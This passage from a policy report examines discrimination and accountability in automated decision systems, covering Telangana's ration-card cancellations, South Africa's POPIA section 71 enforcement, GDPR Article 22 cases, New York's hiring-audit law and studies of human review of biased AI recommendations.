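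The first complaint has some merit. Census figures cannot distinguish a lender that unfairly refuses Black applicants from one that receives few applications from Black people with good credit, although a lender's own figures may leave out people it discouraged from applying. The second complaint is weaker where software makes the decision, because a lender can search for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap, using race only to measure the gap and not to decide on applicants.

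Complaints give little idea of the effect so far. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints to private fair housing groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. But cuts in federal funding forced some of those groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. HUD and the Justice Department also refused to share their complaint data with the alliance, for the first time since the annual report began in 1996. Bhutta and colleagues had warned that their small unexplained gap came from a closely supervised market, and that open discrimination might return if enforcement weakened. Their data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether that has happened.

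### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who is too well off for subsidised food. It joins records from about thirty government departments into a profile of each household. The departments do not all use the same identity number, so the software compares names, addresses and other details to estimate whether two records belong to the same person, a process called entity resolution. A household can lose its ration card if its profile shows that it owns a car, for example.

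The fullest account is an Al Jazeera investigation from January 2024. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Bismillah Bee was affected because the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. People in this position had to prove that the record was wrong, and even when they proved it, officials often preferred the software's result.

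Such mistakes can be common even if the matching is accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 households with ration cards own a car. The software correctly identifies all 20 but also wrongly matches 2 percent of the other 980, or about 20 households. It has classified about 98 percent of the households correctly, but about half of those it flags do not own a car.

In April 2022, after the activist S.Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks on about 1.9 million cancelled cards. By July, 491,899 households had asked for a check. Officials had processed 205,734 of these requests and found 15,471 of those households (7.5 percent) eligible.

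That figure, sometimes read as the system's error rate, could be too high or too low. Households that knew they did not qualify had less reason to apply, so the error rate may be lower among those that did not apply. Others had moved away or never heard about the checks. The inspections took place up to six years after the cancellations, by which time a household's finances might have improved or worsened. The only firm number is the minimum of 15,471 households, less than 1 percent of cancelled cards.

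The SRD grant's database checks match applicants by identity number, so the record usually belongs to the right person even when it is out of date, whereas Samagra Vedika can attach a correct and current record to the wrong person. Both systems made poor people correct the government's data, and in both cases it took a court to question the method. India's data protection statute of 2023 would not have helped, because it contains no right against solely automated decisions.

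The published figures on the cancellations do not appear to include caste or religion, so they cannot show whether the errors fell more heavily on the Scheduled Castes or on Muslims. Name matching could well work worse for communities where many people share a few names, or where clerks spell the same name in several ways, because the software has less information to tell people apart. An audit that compared false matches by community would show whether some were affected more than others.

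### Why American fairness methods transfer badly

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that an audit designed for the United States could miss much of this. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and reviewed news reports and policy documents on Indian systems.

Their first objection is that American methods generally assume a data set describes people reasonably accurately, and test whether the model treats groups in it differently. Half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and models fitted the people with the richest digital records, typically middle-class men. The thin-file problem therefore recurs on a much larger scale, and a test on that data can show equal treatment because the people most likely to suffer are missing from it.

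Most fairness research examines race and gender, but an audit in India also has to consider caste and religion. Caste is difficult to measure because India has thousands of local castes, which official statistics combine into a few broad categories. A lender could approve applicants from one of these categories, the Other Backward Classes, as often as upper-caste applicants, while refusing applicants from one poor caste within it far more often. Splitting the data by individual caste would reveal this, but many of the groups would be too small for a reliable estimate.

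American legal ideas may not fit India either. The country reserves a share of public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, so different cut-offs for different groups are established in public life. A researcher who adopted the American reluctance to use group-specific cut-offs would rule out a remedy that many Indians accept, though the quotas do not extend to private lending.

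The broadest criticism is that a fair model achieves little where nobody can hold its owner accountable. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute the American restrictions on face recognition to public data, an active press, and companies that respond to reports of bias. They found these much weaker in India, where governments adopt AI readily and often too early. The Telangana case partly supports their finding, because years passed before a court ordered field checks. But it also shows that Indian journalists, activists and judges can expose a faulty system without any formal measure of fairness.

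Interviews with 36 experts can identify such problems but cannot show how common they are. Later work suggests that some American methods transfer to India once researchers change the categories. In 2022 Bhatt, Dev and colleagues built tests of language models around Indian regions, religions and castes. The paired tests of caste surnames described earlier adapt an American design in the same way. These tests work because researchers invent the applicants and so need no records about real people. Measuring how real borrowers or ration-card holders are treated is much harder, and the criticism by Sambasivan and colleagues still applies there.

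### Namibia

Namibia should be the closest test of the South African pattern, because South Africa's government applied much the same policy there. In the 1960s it began to divide much of the land into ethnic homelands, and in 1980 it set up a separate authority for each official population group. The 1990 Constitution abolished those authorities but did not redistribute the land. In 2018 the national statistics agency found that "previously advantaged" owners, who are mostly white, held 70 percent of freehold farmland.

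In Namibia, the boundary between freehold and communal land still affects credit. The state owns the communal areas, which largely correspond to the former homelands, and residents have rights of use that they generally cannot mortgage. A lender that scores applicants on property or collateral would therefore favour the groups that could own land before 1990. This is an inference from land law. No study appears to have measured approvals, prices or fraud findings by race in any automated system in Namibia.

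Loan applicants in Namibia also have fewer rights than those in South Africa. Lenders still work under old South African credit statutes, which don't require them to give a reason for refusing a loan, as South Africa's National Credit Act does. The central bank licenses credit bureaux under regulations from 2014. Drafts of a data protection law have circulated for years, but parliament had not passed one by mid-2025. Unless it has since, Namibians have no counterpart to section 71.

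Namibia's Constitution forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, ethnic origin and social or economic status, and it requires officials to act fairly and reasonably. A person turned away by government software could rely on both protections, but a bank's customer could rely only on the ban on discrimination, and would struggle to show a pattern of discrimination without figures broken down by race.

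### What each country records about race and caste

The same lending software could run in all four countries, but outsiders would learn very different things about it:

| | Credit records | Other official records | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Race on each mortgage application, seldom on other loans | Race in the census | Gaps in mortgage refusals and prices; researchers with confidential access can also hold credit risk constant |
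| South Africa | Totals of home loan applications by race | Population group in the census and in employers' reports | At most, raw refusal rates for home loans |
| India | No caste | Scheduled Castes and Tribes in the census; caste certificates for quotas | Differences between areas, and paired tests with invented applicants |
| Namibia | No race | Employers' reports on racially disadvantaged staff; home language in surveys | Almost nothing about credit |

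Data on applicants' finances matter as much as data on their race when explaining gaps in loan refusals. Until 2018 the American mortgage data included race and income but not credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues show that those older fields explain little of the gap in refusals, so a researcher using them might have blamed lenders for most of it. South Africa's totals would be even less informative because they also leave out income. If a bank published refusal rates of 18 and 8 percent for two racial groups, nobody outside the bank could tell whether 2 points or all 10 points of the difference were unexplained.

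India's next census is due to ask everyone's caste for the first time since 1931, with the main count planned for February 2027. Researchers could then compare where different castes live with lending or welfare decisions by area, although the census would not add caste to loan applications.

Recording people's race or caste carries risks. South Africa's apartheid state used its register of race to discriminate, and a lender that holds applicants' caste could use it against them. Keeping the information from the people who build and run the model reduces that risk but, as at some American lenders, can make a biased model harder to fix. Governments often hold the necessary data already. Telangana surveyed its households by caste in 2024, so it could compare the answers with its list of cancelled ration cards and publish the totals without naming anyone.

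## What compliance evidence shows about these rights

The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, has had the power to act on breaches of section 71 since 1 July 2021. No fine, enforcement notice or court judgment based on the section appears to be public. Companies may have changed their systems to avoid enforcement, so this absence alone does not prove that the right has failed. A fair assessment needs separate evidence on whether organisations have proper procedures, whether people use the right, whether anyone enforces it, and whether decisions change as a result. There is less evidence on each of these questions than on the one before, and almost none on the last.

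### Procedures on paper

The Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) reports that 41 percent of public bodies and 2 percent of private bodies had registered an information officer, the person responsible for compliance. The 2 percent is a share of about two million registered private bodies, many of them presumably tiny, so it is weak evidence about banks and insurers. At a briefing in August 2026, described in Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026), the regulator said that private companies generally complied better than public bodies, partly because many already had compliance departments. But a company with an information officer can still lack a procedure for hearing someone its software has turned down.

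Davis and Trott (2024), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, found that the Information Regulator had issued no guidance on section 71, and that codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaux existed but had not been published. However, the regulator's *Media Statements* list an October 2022 announcement about codes for both sectors. The status of these codes matters because a code with suitable safeguards can exempt a lender's decisions from the section's prohibition.

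Davis and Trott counted 30 African data protection laws, in force or in draft, with a provision on automated decisions. Benin's law goes the furthest. It requires organisations to get approval before they use automated processing that could exclude people from a service or contract, and to tell people that the decision was automated. The law also provides for a public list of such systems. If South Africa had a similar list, loan applicants could at least see which lenders automate their decisions.

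### What happens when people ask

In 2022 two lawyers tested whether customers could find out how companies profile them. *Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection* (Davis and Hunter, 2022) describes their requests to 14 leading companies in finance, retail and e-commerce and to two government departments. At least one member of the research team was a customer of each company. Nearly a third of the companies never replied, and only half gave a substantive answer. Financial companies generally confirmed that they used automated processing, but in terms too vague to be useful. One major bank passed the request to its fraud department, and another briefly sent it to human resources.

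The sample was small. The regulator's enforcement powers were only about a year old at the time, so companies may answer better now. The requests asked about profiling in general. Someone who had just been refused a loan would have a stronger claim to specific information, but nobody appears to have tested requests of that kind.

People mostly complain to the Information Regulator about things other than automated decisions. It received 1,044 complaints under POPIA in 2023/24, according to its *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024), and more than 3,800 in the year before the August 2026 briefing. ITWeb reports that the subjects named in public include security compromises, direct marketing and the data that gated complexes collect from visitors. A few of the remaining complaints could be about automated decisions. Other complaints about automated decisions may have gone to the credit regulator or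 an ombud, which would count them as complaints about credit.

Lack of awareness is one likely reason. In a nationally representative survey for the 2023/24 report, 33 percent of people knew that they had a right to privacy, and presumably far fewer had heard of section 71. Anyone may ask the regulator to assess whether an organisation complies with POPIA, but nobody did that year. Rejected SRD applicants appeal in large numbers, so apathy is a less convincing explanation. These applicants know that they have been refused and where to object, but a loan applicant may not know that software made the decision.

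### Enforcement by the Information Regulator

The Information Regulator can order an organisation to correct a breach through an enforcement notice, or fine it through an infringement notice. The regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page lists seven notices under POPIA from 2023 to mid-2026. The page gives names and dates but not the sections breached, and it omits some notices, including those to the credit bureau TransUnion and the national standards bureau. It therefore does not rule out a notice concerning section 71.

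Other documents describe what most of the cases were about. The police had circulated details of victims of sexual assault. Attackers had accessed records that the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem held on 3.6 million people. TransUnion's case also followed a security compromise, and FT Rams Consulting's concerned direct marketing. According to Michalsons' *Information Regulator*, a Johannesburg college received a notice in May 2026 after its employees complained. None of these descriptions mentions a decision made by software.

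The fines give the same picture. Mzekandaba (2026), in *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines*, reports the regulator's own account of those it had imposed by September 2026, to which the October fine on First National Bank is added here:

| Organisation | Fine | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | Data security | In court |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Publication of school-leaving exam results | Set aside by the High Court; the regulator is trying to appeal |
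| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Not stated at the briefing | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Not stated at the briefing | Paid |
| Blouberg municipality | R500,000 | A staff member's details on its website | Halved by a court |
| FT Rams Consulting | R100,000 | Direct marketing | Still in process in September |
| First National Bank | R1 million | Exposed data of home loan applicants | Imposed in October 2026 |

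These fines add up to R11.8 million, but by September the regulator had confirmed payment of only R200,000. Its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, said, "We have issued some fines, but we could do better."

The regulator has also examined draft regulations for the SRD grant, the automated system that affects the most South Africans. According to its 2023/24 annual report, they were among six pieces of proposed legislation that it assessed for their effect on personal information and reported on to the justice minister. The report does not describe the regulator's advice, so the public cannot tell whether it raised section 71.

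### Limits on the regulator's powers

A breach of section 71 is hard to punish because POPIA does not make it an offence, and the regulator can fine an organisation only for an alleged offence. The regulator must therefore issue an enforcement notice first. Ignoring the notice is an offence, but Tlakula says the regulator cannot fine an organisation that complies in time.

Suppose a bank's software has refused 10,000 people without giving any of them a chance to respond. The regulator finds out and gives the bank 90 days to introduce a proper procedure. If the bank meets the deadline, it pays no fine for those refusals. The regulator could presumably order it to reopen the cases, but a bank that expects to avoid a fine this way has little financial reason to comply before somebody complains.

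The refused applicants could sue under POPIA, which allows a civil claim for a breach of section 71 without proof that the organisation acted intentionally or negligently. But an applicant claiming compensation for the lost loan would probably have to show that a fair hearing would have changed the result, and the bank holds the records needed to show this. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

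The regulator also has limited resources. In 2023/24 it spent R107.7 million on enforcing both POPIA and the access to information law, and assessed 13 organisations for compliance with POPIA. It has since begun writing to organisations to make them demonstrate compliance before anyone complains. EBnet's *Information Regulator launches POPIA monitoring exercise* lists some of what the regulator wants, including an impact assessment, an incident response plan and the number of complaints received. If the regulator also asked how many decisions software made alone, and how many of those the organisation reversed after hearing from the person affected, it would obtain the first national figures on section 71.

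### The First National Bank fine

The regulator fined First National Bank (FNB) R1 million over a data leak, not over automated lending. Mzekandaba (2026), in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*, reports that a fault in the bank's app exposed information about 88 home loan applicants to 696 unauthorised people. The information included account numbers for nine of the applicants. The regulator found weak security and poor handling of repeated incidents. The published findings do not address how the bank decided on the 88 applications.

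The account numbers probably explain why the regulator could fine FNB without waiting for it to ignore a notice. Section 105 of POPIA makes it an offence to mishandle account numbers in certain circumstances, including where the organisation should have known that substantial harm was likely. There is no equivalent offence for an unlawful automated refusal. The regulator can therefore fine a bank immediately for exposing an applicant's account number, but it first warns a bank that uses software to refuse the same applicant without a hearing.

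Mzekandaba's article also lists TransUnion, Dis-Chem and the police among organisations that the regulator had fined. The regulator's records show enforcement notices in those three cases, and it closed the files on Dis-Chem and the police after they complied. *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a law professor and former member of the regulator, still sees the FNB fine as a sign that the regulator is willing to use its powers. That may be true of data security, where the regulator now has some experience.

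### Should the Information Regulator also regulate AI?

In Mzekandaba's *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member* (2026), Snail ka Mtuze says the Information Regulator should not regulate AI. He calls for an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator on data issues. He wants the president to create it by proclamation now, so that it already exists when the delayed national AI policy arrives.

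The regulator describes its own role more broadly in Mzekandaba's *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (2026), listing automated decision systems among the developments that make its work more important. Tlakula says that without a national AI policy "it's a free for all". Mukelani Dimba, another senior official, complains that developers consult the regulator too late, only when they are about to expand a system. None of them claims in the article that the regulator alone should oversee AI.

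A separate institute could hire people who know how to test models, which the Information Regulator would struggle to do on its present budget. But an institute limited to AI might have no power over simpler systems such as the SRD bank check. Section 71 of POPIA covers automated processing of any kind, so the Information Regulator would still have to enforce it against ordinary software.

### What financial companies say about their own systems

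The financial regulators' survey is the main source on how South African lenders and insurers manage AI. It ran from October to December 2024, and only 220 of the institutions that responded used AI. Participation was voluntary and the answers were self-reported. Hlophe and Mabetha warn that small institutions may be under-represented and that some large ones may not have had time to get internal approval to respond.

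Companies asked about ethics ranked data privacy first, followed by security and accuracy; bias was not in the top three. They also named transparency, explainability and a shortage of skilled staff as significant obstacles to using AI. These answers do not show how many companies compare refusal rates between racial groups, or what the results are.

Hlophe and Mabetha recommend two established techniques, SHAP and LIME, for explaining individual results. SHAP estimates how much each recorded fact raised or lowered a particular score. It could show that a missed payment in 2021 lowered an applicant's score by 30 points and her suburb lowered it by 10, which would help her make representations. It would not show whether the suburb's effect amounts to racial discrimination, because that requires comparing results across many applicants. A company can also run SHAP for its own staff without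 sending the applicant the result.

The survey report overstates the protection that section 71 gives loan applicants. It states that lenders may approve loans automatically, but that rejections require safeguards "like human review and an appeal mechanism". The section requires neither. If the financial regulators made both mandatory for lenders, applicants would have more protection than section 71 gives them. Moonstone reports that the regulators plan a discussion paper on the next steps.

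### Article 22 in Europe

European regulators have enforced their version of the right, but not often. No EU body appears to publish the number of complaints under Article 22 of the GDPR. The best count of cases is in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), for which Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, collected 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidance documents from regulators. That is a small number for four years and about twenty countries, and the guidance documents are not enforcement. The report also shows that regulators often protected people through general rules on fairness and transparency, even where Article 22 did not apply.

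Some cases ended in large fines. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the food delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each, partly over the algorithms that managed their riders. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, again partly over automated decisions, so the first fine evidently had not solved the problem. In 2023 the Berlin regulator fined a bank €300,000 after it refused to tell a customer with a high income and a good credit record why its software had rejected his credit card application. The Hamburg regulator fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. By comparison, the law firm CMS had recorded more than 2,200 GDPR fines of all kinds by March 2025.

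The Berlin case comes closest to what a South African applicant would want from section 71, and it shows that a regulator can enforce a duty to explain a particular refusal. But it began with a customer who had good reason to think the refusal was a mistake. Someone with a low income and a thin credit file would be more likely to accept a refusal, even if the lender had wrongly refused many people like them.

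Asking for an explanation does not reliably produce one in Europe either. In Dexe and colleagues' *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), insurance customers in five countries asked 26 companies how their premiums had been set. The replies had shortcomings and omissions, and the paper suggests that differences between the language versions of the GDPR may have contributed. As in South Africa, the study tested disclosure, and it did not measure whether anyone's premium changed.

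### New York City's hiring audits

A duty to publish results might work better than a right that each person must invoke. New York City has tried this since July 2023 with Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on how unequal the rates may be.

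For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and others could decide that theirs fell outside the law. The law applies only if the score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion, so an employer can give the score slightly less weight and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is hiding a breach.

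Official enforcement did little to resolve this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The New York evidence suggests that disclosure rules work poorly when companies can decide whether they are covered. It is weaker evidence against disclosure in general. South Africa could require every large lender to publish refusal rates, whether software or staff made the decisions, which would remove the main way companies avoid disclosure. No published study appears to show whether New York's audits made hiring more equal.

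### Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight protects applicants. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose job or loan applicants with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

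Participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so having professionals check the system did not prevent discrimination. Making the system fair did more to reduce gender bias in their choices, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

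An American experiment found a similar pattern for race. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports less bleak results from three studies in the Netherlands. None of the studies found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second study, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this effect. It took place shortly after a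 scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the publicity had made officials more alert.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of suspected child neglect and staff decide which ones to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) used four years of records to compare the staff's decisions with what the software alone would have decided. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percent for the software and 9 percent for the staff. This was not a randomised experiment, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, but the difference was large and in the direction that supporters of human review would hope for.

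These workers had an advantage over the laboratory participants because they heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and had the authority to disagree with the score. A bank clerk who sees only a score and the data behind it has little basis for overruling the software, but one who can ask about an unusual deposit or look at years of rent receipts might correct some of its mistakes. So the amount of new information a reviewer receives probably matters more than whether a reviewer is present.

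### When the human step is only nominal

An organisation can take its decisions outside the scope of section 71 by adding a person to the process, without making them any fairer. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applicants from townships and 150 of 1,000 from suburbs. A clerk reviews each recommended refusal and reverses 4 percent of them in both groups. The bank then refuses 288 township applicants and 144 suburban ones, so the township rate is still double. The clerk would have to reverse half of the township refusals, and none of the suburban ones, to make the rates equal.

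If the clerk reverses an equal share in both groups, the ratio stays the same, however large that share is. The bank could use the 4 percent to argue that a person makes the decisions, and it would win on the looser readings of "solely". Staff made all of the medical schemes' fraud findings, and those findings still showed a racial gap.

European courts have begun to close this route. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. The drivers needed a strong, union-backed case and two rounds of litigation to get this ruling, but it shows that a court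 can look past a nominal review. A South African court could likewise test a bank's human review by asking for its override logs.

Even under a strict reading of "solely", section 71 would not apply if the clerk in the example really examined each file and still reversed only 4 percent, and the township rate would still be double. An applicant who wanted to challenge the difference would need equality law instead, as in a Finnish case. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal considered an online credit refusal by Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring used sex, first language, age and place of residence. The applicant would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. The ban restricted which facts the company could use, which a right to human review would not have done.

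### Do the rights deter bad design?

Supporters of these rights can argue that their main benefit is deterrence, which enforcement records don't capture. For example, a bank that drops a crude model because its lawyers are worried about section 71 of POPIA won't appear in a list of fines. The financial regulators' survey offers some support for this argument, because companies named data protection law as the most significant regulatory constraint on their use of AI. But that answer covers all of data protection law, most of which concerns consent and security. A rule that discourages companies from using AI can also block a fair system as easily as a biased one.

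In Germany, after the judgment against it, SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve published criteria, which people can use to calculate their own result. This helps anyone who wants to contest a refusal. SCHUFA had been under public pressure over secrecy for years, so the judgment may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. A score that people can calculate can still disadvantage a group if the criteria reward things its members are less likely to have.

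The claim that the rights help people in court is better supported, at least in Europe. The disputes over SCHUFA's score, the ten-euro phone contract in Austria and the Uber accounts reached judges because the GDPR gave individuals grounds to sue, and the rulings apply to many other people. South African applicants have a similar right and can bring a civil claim to enforce it, but nobody appears to have done so. Until someone does, lenders can only guess how a court would interpret the section, and some may wait for a ruling before they comply, though cautious lenders may comply now.
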